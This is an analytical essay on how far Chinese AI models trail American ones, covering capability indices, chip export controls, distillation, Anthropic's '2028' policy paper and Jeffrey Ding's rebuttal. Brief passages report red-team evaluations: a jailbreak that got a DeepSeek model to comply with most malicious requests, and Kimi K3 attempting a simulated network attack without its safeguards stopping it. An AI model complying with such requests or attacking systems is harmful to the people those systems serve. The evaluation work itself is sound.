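The gap also grows by a day each day until a better Chinese model appears, then shrinks suddenly. If no Chinese model had beaten Kimi K3 by 5 December, the gap would now be about nine months. Chinese developers have released several strong models since July, so the gap on this index is probably nine months at most.

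A lead measured in months can shrink even when the gap in ability barely changes. In late 2025 the best Chinese model was about 9 ECI points and eight months behind. Since January 2026, according to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models, most of which are Chinese, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 points and four months. As the blogger thezvi put it in *On Kimi K3*, "the months are denser now", because American models were improving faster and so covered about the same distance in less time.

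### Two surprises

Before 2025, many Americans thought that scarce chips and the Communist Party's control over what models could say would keep Chinese developers years behind. According to Chow's *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (2026), some experts put the American lead at three years or more when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. In early 2024, Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, said that China was at least two years behind (Fortune, 2024). He probably meant it, since he had every reason to talk up his own industry. But he was too pessimistic, because a Chinese model passed GPT-4 that May.

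Then in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a cheap model that could reason step by step, and stock markets around the world fell. R1 scored 139.3 on the ECI, a little below OpenAI's o1, which was a month older. It scored about the same as Grok 3, which the American company xAI released a month later, although Epoch AI estimates that xAI used nearly 90 times as much computing to train its model. The comparison somewhat favors R1, since that version of Grok 3 did not reason step by step. Even so, R1 gave good reason to doubt that the shortage of chips would keep China years behind.

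Some people then overcorrected. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (April 2025) predicted that China would probably match American models within the year, though it added that total computing capacity mattered more. Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University said in China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) that the gap had shrunk from two or three years before DeepSeek to two or three months since. The ECI shows a smaller change. On that index, the gap was never more than 14 months before DeepSeek, and it had not fallen below four months by the end of 2025.

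In the spring of 2026, officials in Washington were relying on estimates that Chinese developers were six to 12 months behind, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). In early July the research firm SemiAnalysis wrote that Chinese developers were "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier", as quoted in The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*. About a week later Moonshot, a Chinese company with roughly 300 employees, announced Kimi K3. The testing company Artificial Analysis ranked it third in the world. Axios declared the American lead gone, and The Algorithmic Bridge's *Moonshot is Chinese But Its AI Models Are From Another Planet* put the gap at zero months. By September Kimi K3 had dropped to ninth, behind newer American models, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026).

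Kimi K3 should have surprised people less than it did. The gap of 4.4 to 5.3 months was within the range Epoch had recorded since 2023, though at the short end. A separate measure by Bloomberg Intelligence, a research firm, had already fallen from 9 per cent in May to 6 per cent in June, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). Officials who relied on a single April estimate of eight months for one DeepSeek model would have missed this.

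### The LessWrong audit

In 2025 a writer on LessWrong, a forum where many people worry about AI risk, listed failed predictions by people in that community. *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?* accuses them of systematically underestimating China and never admitting it. One of them had written that China had "neither the resources nor any interest" in competing to develop AGI. Another, Connor Leahy, had said there was "no appreciable risk from non-Western countries".

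Leahy replied that the remark came from a podcast two years earlier, when only American companies were stoking the race, and that he had since changed his mind. He compared the criticism to blaming someone for saying in 2006 that there was no recession. That is a fair defence of what he said about the situation at the time, but people who heard "no appreciable risk" would also have taken it as a forecast.

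Another reader argued that the main predictions had held up because China lacked compute, its leaders valued control, and nobody had said it couldn't copy American advances quickly. This seems too generous, since plenty of people had said copying them would take years.

The audit also listed Garrison Lovely's doubts that China was racing to build AGI. When the audit's author asked what would change his mind, Lovely suggested a large concentration of compute in state-run projects. The author replied that China had "obviously caught up", however one defined a race.

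They were arguing about two different assumptions. A strong model from DeepSeek is good evidence against the belief that China can't compete, but weak evidence about whether the Chinese state wants to reach AGI first, since a company could build the same model for commercial reasons. The author's claim that China had caught up was also premature, because at the end of 2025 no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, released that April.

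### The record so far

| When | Who | Claim | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2022 | Experts cited by Chow | US three or more years ahead | Too long: 14 months at most on the ECI |
| About 2023 | Connor Leahy | No appreciable risk from non-Western countries | No measure or date, so hard to score; he has since changed his mind |
| Early 2024 | Joe Tsai | China at least two years behind | Too long, on the same measure |
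| April 2025 | RAND | China would probably match US models that year | Wrong on the ECI, about right on Stanford's measure |
| 2025 | Author of the LessWrong audit | China had "obviously caught up" | Wrong on the ECI |
| July 2026 | SemiAnalysis | Chinese developers too short of compute to truly reach the frontier | Third on Artificial Analysis days later, but four to five months behind on the ECI |
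| July 2026 | Axios | US lead gone | Kimi K3 was ninth by September |
| July 2026 | scaling01 | Chinese models will score 161 on the ECI between 28 December 2026 and 18 June 2027 | Not yet due |

Stanford's 2026 AI Index called the gap "effectively closed" because the best American model was only 2.7 per cent ahead in March. Whether RAND's forecast was right therefore depends on which measure its readers had in mind.

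The early forecasts mostly underrated China and the later ones mostly overrated it. American estimates of rival weapons also erred in both directions. But people tend to remember and quote the claims that failed, so the list can't show which mistake is more common. Only scaling01 named both a measure and a range of dates.

### Why honest estimates differ

A model's ranking can vary widely from test to test. Moonshot's Kimi K3 came first on a test of building web pages, with 1,679 points to 1,631 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to The Decoder. But it solved about 39 per cent of problems on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, while some American models solved close to 90 per cent. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks it chose itself, and scaling01 noticed that none of them covered hacking or serious mathematics.

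The April evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), the US government's AI testing centre, is a careful example of the effect. The benchmarks in DeepSeek's own report implied that the model was about two months behind. CAISI used tests it had chosen in advance, two of them not public, and concluded that the gap was about eight months.

CAISI treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the chance of success is 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)), so a model has an even chance on a task that matches its ability. CAISI's analysts estimate every θ and δ at once from the models' passes and failures, weighting the five tested subjects equally. On CAISI's scale, an extra 200 points triples the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 would have about a 93 per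 cent chance of solving a task that DeepSeek V4 would solve half the time.

On three mathematics contests, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 scored almost the same, partly because both were close to 100 per cent. On PortBench, a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, GPT-5.5 scored 78 per cent and DeepSeek V4 scored 44 per cent. Private tests are usually a better guide to ability because developers can train a model on public benchmarks or very similar material.

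CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also runs the chip controls, so a sceptic might suspect it of flattering American companies. But it committed to its tests before seeing the results, and it reported that DeepSeek V4 was cheaper to use than the nearest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks. In its first evaluation of DeepSeek, in 2025, CAISI had found the company's models behind on both cost and performance.

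Here are the main estimates side by side:

| Measure | Reading | Model and date |
|---|---|---|
| ECI, calculated by scaling01 | 4.4 to 5.3 months | Kimi K3, July 2026 |
| CAISI, five subjects | About 8 months | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 |
| Artificial Analysis index, calculated by scaling01 | 1.2 to 1.6 months | Kimi K3, July 2026 |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, reported by China Daily | About 3 per cent | After DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, September 2026 |

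The Artificial Analysis index gives more than half its weight to agents and short coding tasks, so scaling01 treats it as a measure of everyday usefulness. Percentages like Bloomberg Intelligence's don't convert into months, because a 3 per cent lead might take weeks or most of a year to close, depending on how quickly scores are rising.

High scores may also overstate how useful a model is at work. thezvi points out that Moonshot ran all of Kimi K3's benchmarks at maximum effort, which usually took far more computing than American models need on similar tests. He guesses that the real gap was about six months. Yet buyers don't always need the best model. In *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026), Ameya Kanitkar, whose company measures how businesses use AI, says Chinese models handle about 75 per cent of engineering tasks reasonably well at a fifth of the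 cost.

Published scores leave out models that companies have not released. Anthropic launched Mythos Preview in April 2026 without a general release, and its staff had been using it since February. scaling01 puts Mythos Preview's ECI at about 161, well above Kimi K3's. Including such models doesn't change the backward-looking gap, which is how long ago American models were as good as the best Chinese model is now, but it does affect the forward-looking gap, which is how long Chinese developers will take to match the best American model. On current trends, they would match Mythos Preview 11 months after its launch.

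A model's score also doesn't measure how many copies its developer can run. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI. If two companies had equally good models but one could run ten times as many copies, that company could serve more customers or do more research.

### Learning from American models

The size of the gap may depend partly on American developers, because Chinese developers can use distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes how researchers in Shanghai selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them and built 10,750 training examples for an Alibaba model. They paid for each answer to a hard question once and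 could then reuse it. Distillation is legal and common, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models to train competitors.

In September 2026 the FBI and two other US agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, of using this method since 2024 to extract "capabilities worth billions". China called the accusation groundless. A US official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason the gap had narrowed, but two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor among several, along with better engineering and algorithms. Chinese developers have certainly found efficiencies of their own. One analyst told Osmonbekov that they had cut the cost of a central step in these models about tenfold. In that step, the model works out which pieces of text bear on one another.

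Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations notes that Kimi K3 often identifies itself as Anthropic's Claude. This is weak evidence of a deliberate campaign, because Claude's writing is all over the internet and any model trained on enough of it might do the same.

In July the British and American testing centres asked models to turn 41 known software flaws into working attacks (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). The best American models gained full control of the target in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. The Decoder thought the results lent support to the distillation allegations. American developers block most requests for help with hacking, so a model trained on their models' outputs would have had little chance to learn those skills. But Kimi K3 is also weak at hard mathematics, which American models do not refuse to do. A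 company that concentrated on coding would have produced a model with much the same strengths and weaknesses.

American developers have improved their defences against distillation, which allows a better test of whether it was the main cause of the catch-up. If it was, the gap should widen over the next year. Zhipu's next flagship, GLM-5.5, missed its planned November release partly because of these defences, according to a source quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). However, the new limits on overseas data centres took effect in the same month and could also widen the gap. Comparing developers that rented chips abroad with those that didn't would help separate the two causes.

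### Which gap matters for which decision

The right measure depends on what a government is trying to decide. If it fears that the first country to automate AI research will gain lasting power, it should look at the forward-looking gap and count unreleased models, because those models would do the research. If it wants the world to run on American technology, usefulness for the price matters more, and the American lead on that measure is already small. China Daily reported that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was the most-used model in the month to early October on OpenRouter, a service that lets developers switch between models.

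The risk of misuse depends on whether a model that anyone can download is good enough to do harm, and hardly at all on how far it trails the leading models. In one of ten attempts, Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The day after the launch, a writer summarised by OODA Loop had predicted that it was not a frontier model and probably lacked dangerous hacking skills. The first claim was right, but the second was only partly right, since the testers concluded that the model could attack small, poorly defended systems on its own.

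A government considering whether to slow its own AI companies also needs to know how doing so would change the gap. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) ask this about American developers in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*. If American developers slowed, Chinese developers who depend on American models would catch up for a while and then have less to learn from, while those with their own methods could overtake. The current gap doesn't show which would happen, so the argument about distillation matters more for this decision than the number of months.

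People who think China has caught up should expect a Chinese model to lead the ECI, or to match the best American models on CAISI's private tests, within the next year. If none does, they should drop that claim. People who think the United States has a secure lead of six months or more should drop theirs if two Chinese flagship models in a row come within three months of the best American models on the same tests. Kimi K3 is already some evidence against their view.

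The next dated forecast, from scaling01, comes due soon. If a Chinese model scores 161 on the ECI before 28 December, that would be earlier than scaling01's range and would suggest that the trend lines understate how fast Chinese developers are improving. If none has done so by 18 June 2027, that would support the warning in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) that the gap could widen to as much as nine months.

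## Do chip controls and a lead deliver what policy assumes?

If the capability gap widens next year, supporters of chip controls will probably credit the controls. They would still have to show that a longer lead brings the benefits they expect. The fullest argument on both points is in Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May in which the company asks US policymakers for tighter controls.

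Anthropic describes two versions of the year 2028. In one, the United States has largely stopped Chinese developers from smuggling chips, renting them abroad and copying American models, and its own models are 12 to 24 months ahead. In the other it has not, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. The case for pursuing the long lead depends on four beliefs:

- Transformative AI, which Anthropic pictures as a "country of geniuses in a data center", will have arrived by 2028.
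- Tighter controls can stretch the American lead to 12 to 24 months.
- Armies can put new AI abilities to use within weeks.
- A close race makes authoritarian rule stronger and AI developers less careful.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, replied about two weeks later in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. He compares the paper to religious dogma because he sees no openness to contrary evidence in it. Both sides have something at stake, since Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies it wants to restrict and Ding has written a book, *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, on how slowly technologies like AI spread.

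Ding also objects that Anthropic considers only two scenarios. Tight controls could leave the lead small if Chinese companies found other chips, and the lead could grow under loose controls if American developers improved faster. The controls would not have made the difference Anthropic expects in either case, and neither of its scenarios covers these outcomes.

### When transformative AI arrives

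In January 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would arrive in 2026 or 2027. Ding asks why the date is now 2028 and jokes that AGI is "always two years away from being two years away". This complaint is weaker than it looks because Anthropic expects such systems "to have arrived" by 2028, which could mean 2027. AI has also improved very quickly this year, including in mathematics.

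Anthropic's own example is Mythos Preview, the model it gave to selected partners in April. With its help, the makers of the Firefox web browser fixed more security bugs that month than in all of 2025. We would expect such a large jump in one skill if transformative AI were two years away, but also if AI were becoming very good at software and mathematics and improving more slowly elsewhere.

This belief is hard to test because there is no agreement on what counts as "a country of geniuses". In 2028, Anthropic could say it had arrived and Ding could say it hadn't. One possible test is whether people at Anthropic still choose and direct most of its experiments at the end of 2028. If they do, the forecast will have failed. Anthropic could publish the share of experiments that people choose and direct every year until then.

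### From a new model to a fielded weapon

Anthropic says a government could field abilities such as autonomous targeting, finding flaws in software and coordinating swarms of drones "in weeks, not years." Ding replies that AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity, and that such technologies spread slowly. The more than ten he studied for his book took decades. In *Engines of Power* (2021), Ding says that electricity changed armies gradually, and more through communications, transport and logistics than through dramatic new weapons.

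Ding also checked Anthropic's source for "weeks". It is about the war in Ukraine, where the cycle of developing and testing weapons has shrunk to weeks. He thinks people have exaggerated the role of AI in the drones used there.

Recent American experience is closer to Ding's view. Alvin Graylin, a technology executive and Asia Society fellow, writes that the US military can take more than 12 months to certify a model for national security work. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, he writes that American planners reportedly used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model then 20 months old, for operations against Iran this year. He adds that Chinese agencies face far fewer such delays, which partly supports Anthropic's fear.

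When technology spreads slowly, small differences in how fast each side adopts it can outweigh a lead in inventing it. Suppose the best American model is 12 months ahead of the best Chinese one. If the American army takes 20 months to put a model into use, it will have the better model only if the Chinese army takes more than 8 months. If both armies took ten years, the American army would still be a year ahead. But if the Chinese army took eight years and the American army ten, the Chinese army would be a year ahead, even though China's best models were weaker.

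The best reply to Ding is that no earlier technology could help improve or install itself. A factory switching to electricity in 1900 had to buy motors, rewire its building and retrain its workers. An AI agent can write much of the software needed to fit it into an office, and a better agent can do more of that work. A reader who admires Ding's book complained in a comment on ChinAI that Ding gave this possibility a single sentence.

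Ding's one example is an OpenAI project in which three engineers built a software product without writing any code by hand. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up "AI slop", and their main job changed from writing code to designing the conditions in which AI agents worked. Ding argues that an entire army or economy would need years to adjust in the same way. It seems right that people would need that long, but an experiment with three engineers can't establish it, and better models may do the cleanup themselves.

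Evidence from 2026 is mixed. Firefox's developers got results from Mythos Preview within weeks, but they already had engineers who could check and repair what it found. Microsoft calls AI the fastest-spreading general-purpose technology in history, but it counts users, and people used electric light long before factories were rebuilt around electric motors. On balance, "weeks" is believable for finding software flaws, which a small team can do from its desks, but much less so for targeting and drone swarms, which need hardware, testing and trained troops.

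Anthropic should give up the claim for those two uses if every well-documented case of an army fielding a frontier model by the end of 2028 involves a delay of more than a year. If several armies have used new models in combat within three months of release by then, Ding's history is a poor guide to AI.

### Would China use AI better?

Anthropic also fears that China could make up for slightly weaker models by using them more widely. But Ding (2024), in *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power*, argues that China is weak at spreading technology, and that it looks stronger than it is because people who rate countries' technological strength pay too much attention to inventions and too little to how widely each country uses them. For example, Chinese businesses use cloud computing, which is how most companies get access to AI, at half the American rate. Ding (2023) made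 a similar case in testimony to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission.

The figures on AI itself are less clear. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from a Washington think tank, compares three surveys:

| Survey | What it counted | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAS and Coleman Parkes, July 2024 | Organisations using generative AI | 83% | 65% |
| McKinsey, March 2025 | Organisations using AI | 56% (Greater China) | 57% (North America) |
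| Microsoft, November 2025 | Working-age people using AI | 15.4% | 26.3% |

China had about 2.03 million factory robots in 2024, against 394,000 in the United States. But the Microsoft figures imply that China has about 4.4 times as many working-age people, so it has only about 16 per cent more robots per working-age person.

These figures are too weak to support Ding's claim that his work "thoroughly debunks" the idea that China would win on adoption. They don't support Anthropic's fear either. Chinese models have been only months behind since 2024, so if Anthropic is right, Chinese use should already be catching up. If Microsoft's figure for China is still well below its figure for the US at the end of 2028, Anthropic's fear was probably misplaced.

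### What the controls have stopped

Moonshot provides some of the best evidence that the controls hurt. The US government says the company bought Nvidia's Blackwell systems and rented time on foreign clouds to train its models (Ferreira, 2026, *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*). In early November it was reportedly looking for Nvidia chips in European data centres (Hess, 2026, *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*). *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that Moonshot also signed a deal for 32 servers in China containing banned Nvidia chips. Moonshot disputes the documents. Such servers normally hold eight chips each, so the deal would cover only about 256.

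Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal to use Blackwell chips in Indonesia the week of the November rule, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reports that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses overseas data centres entirely.

If Moonshot could train just as well on Chinese chips, it would have little reason to search for American ones in Europe, Indonesia and China itself. So the same events show that the controls leak and that they hurt the company. Because searching costs money, Moonshot's actions are better evidence than predictions by Moonshot or anyone else.

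Anthropic relies partly on statements by Chinese executives, one of whom called the effect of supplying restricted American chips to China "huge, really huge". It dismisses Chinese officials who call the controls futile, on the grounds that they probably want to influence Washington. This distinction is partly reasonable, since an executive who admits that controls hurt gives Americans a reason to keep them. But the same executive also dismissed the worry that imports would slow China's self-sufficiency. That argument is directed at Beijing, which has restricted imports of American chips, so the executive also had a motive to influence policy.

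Beijing's restrictions also make it harder to measure what American controls do. By the spring, the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, had suggested that Chinese companies had bought no H200 chips since Washington allowed the sales. If Chinese developers fall further behind, Beijing's restrictions will be part of the cause.

### Can tighter controls produce a lead of a year or more?

Anthropic cites a study estimating that stronger American restrictions would leave the United States with about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector, which is between Rhodium's projections of 5 and 17 times for 2030. But in 2025 Anthropic already spent more than ten times as much on compute as two leading Chinese developers, and the American lead stayed under a year, so a compute advantage of that size does not automatically bring a lead of 12 to 24 months.

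Anthropic argues that Chinese developers stay close by evading the controls and copying American models. It notes that US prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers containing advanced chips to China. It also cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models in Southeast Asia.

This explanation is plausible, but it could protect the belief from any result, because its supporters can credit the controls if the gap grows and blame the loopholes if it stays small. Analysts treated the failure to find Iraqi weapons in much the same way.

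The November rule makes the belief easier to test by closing one of the main loopholes. According to Morrison Foerster, it adds up the compute of linked data centres, so a provider can't stay under the threshold by splitting a Chinese customer's work between sites. It also covers chips that a data centre bought for another purpose and later turns over to Chinese customers. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, unless the buyer is a qualifying company based in the United States. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

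The rule on data centres applies only when the exporter has "knowledge" of how the chips will be used, so a supplier that asks few questions may escape it, at least until investigators find records showing that it knew.

Developers will keep releasing models they trained before the rule, so results from early 2027 will show little about its effect. The end of 2027 is a fair deadline for judging it. If the rule has stayed in force and the best Chinese model is still less than six months behind on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the claim that controls can produce a 12-to-24-month lead by 2028 will be hard to defend. Officials who might blame smuggling for that result should estimate now how many chips are being smuggled, so they can't choose a convenient number later.

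Moonshot's forecast can serve as an earlier check. It implies that the company now releases a major model about every six months. Kimi K3 came out in July, so a successor in January would mostly reflect its old access to chips. If Moonshot released another by autumn 2027, after losing its overseas data centres, the forecast would have been too pessimistic.

### What Huawei can replace

Huawei is China's main hope for replacing American chips. AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026), a Reuters report, credits the controls with helping it become a prominent supplier. The company plans to launch two new AI chips in 2027. Since each of its chips is weaker than Nvidia's best, Huawei links many together, and it says its largest systems can support up to a million. Linking chips works only if they can exchange data quickly enough. Huawei has shipped more than 1,000 smaller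 linked systems to over 370 customers, but it did not say how many chips they contain.

Chinese developers can more easily use these chips to run a finished model than to train one. *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) reported in June that Huawei chips had helped to refine a DeepSeek model, but that Chinese chipmakers were still struggling with training. On 1 December DeepSeek published the software it uses to run its models on Huawei's Ascend chips. *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* (Chu, 2026), in the state-run Global Times, says this will spare other companies the slow work of adapting their own software.

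DeepSeek reportedly plans to train its next main model, V5, on Huawei's Ascend 950 chips, with full training possibly starting in 2027, according to industry sources cited by the Chinese newspaper STAR Market Daily (Li, 2026, *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*). Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei by 2028 or even 2027, partly because it cannot buy the compute it needs.

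Huawei's biggest problem is making enough chips. An analysis that Anthropic cites expects the company to produce 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Huawei's output could still grow over that period. If Nvidia tripled its output, Huawei could increase its own by half and still fall from 4 to 2 per cent of Nvidia's. Anthropic published these figures in May, and in September Huawei moved the launch of its next training chip forward by nine months. But it also admitted that supply could not keep up with demand, according to Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*. The earlier launch won't help much if the factories can't meet that demand.

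Analysts quoted in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* expect Chinese chips to take nearly all of the home market. That could happen while Chinese developers remain short of compute, if the total supply of chips is small.

It is unclear how much of this the controls caused. Anthropic points out that Beijing was spending heavily on chips for years before they began. Graylin agrees with Chan that the controls sped up the Chinese alternatives, but adds that these are still one or two generations behind. Kulacki (2025), in *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI*, written for the Union of Concerned Scientists, concludes that American restrictions have failed to slow China's technology. But he also says that nobody can know how it would have developed without them, which, if true, makes his conclusion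 impossible to establish.

The controls can hurt Chinese developers now and help Huawei later. Ding points out that which effect matters more depends on when transformative AI arrives. If it arrives by 2028, a Chinese chip industry that matures in the 2030s will be too late to change who developed it first. If AI takes a decade or more to affect national power, the early benefit will fade, and the United States will have pushed China into building a chip supply that Washington can't cut off. People who disagree about chip controls may therefore agree about how the controls affect Huawei and disagree only about how soon AI will affect national power.

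DeepSeek V5 is the clearest test. If by the end of 2027 DeepSeek has trained it mainly on Huawei chips and it is within six months of the best American models, that would directly refute the belief that controls can keep China well behind. If DeepSeek goes back to Nvidia chips or has not released V5 by the end of 2028, people who call the controls self-defeating should lower their confidence. Outsiders would need some way to check which chips DeepSeek used. Anthropic cites US government and media reports that the company trained its latest model on banned American chips.

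### The internet was going to bring democracy

Anthropic argues that dictators have always needed many people to watch and punish the population, and that AI could remove this need. On this view, if China led in AI, it would strengthen repression at home and, by exporting its AI systems, abroad.

Ding agrees that AI surveillance is a serious problem, but not that China would entrench authoritarian rule around the world if it caught up with the United States. He says that view probably repeats the mistake of people who thought the internet would spread democracy, "just in the other direction". He quotes the internet scholars Christopher Yoo and Alex Mueller, who argue that the internet did not free China, Russia or Iran, and that Chinese-style internet controls should be no more likely to make a government repressive if it isn't already.

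Bill Clinton said in a speech that the genie of freedom would not go back into the bottle, and joked that controlling the internet would be like nailing Jell-O to the wall. The Chinese government did manage to control it. Clinton's mistake was to predict a political result from what the technology made possible, without asking who would control it.

The parallel is less convincing for China itself. Internet optimists expected citizens to use the technology against a state that controlled the cables. With AI surveillance, the state is the user, so the technology leads to repression in fewer steps, as it already has in Xinjiang. But Xinjiang also weakens Anthropic's case for a lead. The authorities there used facial recognition and biometric data years before today's frontier models existed, so keeping Chinese models a year behind would not take those tools away.

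Ding's warning is stronger for other countries. He notes that the American company Perplexity offered a version of DeepSeek's R1 retrained to remove its censorship. So the political slant of a model's answers depends on who runs it as well as who built it.

Researchers could also test the claim in other countries by pairing each country that had bought Chinese AI surveillance products by 2020 with a similar one that had not, and comparing their Freedom House scores up to the 2028 edition. If the buyers' scores fall no more than the others', that would be strong evidence against the claim. A bigger fall among the buyers would be weaker evidence for it, because governments that already plan to repress people are more likely to buy the equipment.

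### Does a longer lead make developers careful?

Anthropic's last argument is that companies in a close race will release models too quickly and that governments will hesitate to regulate them. Ding is not convinced that a large American lead makes AI safer. He cites a model of an AI race by Stuart Armstrong and colleagues, in which adding more teams makes a disaster more likely at low levels of capability but less likely at higher ones, if each team knows only its own ability.

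That result is about the number of teams. When the teams know each other's abilities, the same model supports Anthropic's claim about the size of the lead. Each team chooses a level of caution, *s*, between 0 and 1, which is also its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. The team whose ability minus caution is highest wins. A team values a safe win at 1, a rival's safe win at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures hostility, and a disaster at 0.

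Suppose the leader is ahead by *d*, its level of caution is *s*, and the level of hostility is *e*. The follower can win only by choosing a level of caution below *s* − *d*, so winning is worth at most that much to it. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The follower will therefore try to win only if *s* is greater than *d*/*e*, so the leader can raise its caution to *d*/*e* without prompting the follower to compete. With hostility of 0.5, a lead of 0.1 allows a caution of 0.2, and a lead of 0.3 allows 0.6.

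But in this model only the lead over the nearest rival matters, and Anthropic's nearest rival is OpenAI or Google. In Anthropic's preferred version of 2028, the few leading companies are all American, so holding China back would not widen the leader's margin over its nearest rival. The argument works only if American companies or their government could agree to slow down together once China was far behind. Graylin doubts that China is what stops them from doing so now, and notes that Chinese AI companies are among the most heavily regulated in the world.

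Anthropic also points to poor safety practices in China. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of last year. When US government testers used a common trick to get round safeguards, one DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for American models. These are good reasons to worry about powerful Chinese models that anyone can download, but they don't show that American developers become more careless when the gap is small, which the argument depends on.

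Researchers could check that without waiting for 2028. The gap on the Epoch index narrowed between late 2025 and July 2026, when Kimi K3 came out. If Anthropic is right, American companies should have spent less time testing their models before release as the gap shrank. The companies could publish those testing times by the middle of 2027. If the times did not fall, the claim that a close race with China weakens safety would be much weaker.

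## Would China accept limits on AI, and what does it assume about the United States?

If a close race does make developers careless, one remedy would be an agreement between the United States and China to limit AI. Some Americans think this is hopeless because China will never slow down, or will sign an agreement and then break it. Others think a party so anxious to control everything will want to control AI too, which would make its leaders natural partners on safety. There is evidence for both beliefs, but nobody has tested either, because Washington has not publicly offered Beijing a binding limit. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that when the two presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, and Xi called for AI to stay under human control.

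### Rules at home

China regulates AI heavily. *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, from the newsletter AI Safety in China by the Beijing organisation Concordia AI, describes plans for eight security standards for AI agents. They deal mostly with faults such as data leaks, but some of the proposed measures would limit how independently an agent can act. The Ministry of State Security has also issued a safety guide to OpenClaw, a popular AI agent, titled "Safe Lobster Farming Manual". The phrase drew more than a million views on one Chinese social network, according to the newsletter.

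Better evidence comes from a state-affiliated think tank, which had no obvious reason to embarrass developers but found that most of the coding models it tested lacked adequate safeguards against use in cyberattacks. However, AI Safety in China reports that the think tank also ranked the loss of human control over AI as a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term.

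Two Americans who attended the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July left with different impressions. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), Graylin writes that Chinese developers treat safety as a matter of obeying the rules, and that regulators mainly want to control information. Paul Triolo thinks Chinese views on safety have changed greatly in a year. He heard a leading safety researcher joke that Xi's remarks on safety "could have been written by me". Both may be right, since Graylin was mainly describing developers and regulators and Triolo research institutes, but any agreement would need the developers and regulators.

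A party that fears losing control of AI has a reason to want limits on it, but the same desire for control would make it dislike foreign inspectors in its laboratories. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) supports dialogue on catastrophic risks but warns that parts of the Chinese state's idea of safety are "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies". An American official and a Chinese official could both sign a text promising "safe" AI, with the American meaning models that won't help to make a virus and the Chinese official meaning models that won't discuss Tiananmen.

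It is also unclear who in China would enforce a limit. The Shanghai AI Laboratory can evaluate advanced models, but Triolo found little public evidence that the lab has the legal power to demand access to other developers' models before release.

### Promises abroad

China's record of keeping agreements is mixed, and seems to depend partly on whether anyone could check its compliance. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, it has accepted hundreds of international inspections of its chemical industry. In 2015 Xi promised Barack Obama that China would not hack companies to steal trade secrets. The security firm FireEye recorded a sharp fall in Chinese break-ins, though the fall had begun a year before the promise. By 2018 a senior official at the US National Security Agency was saying that China had broken the promise.

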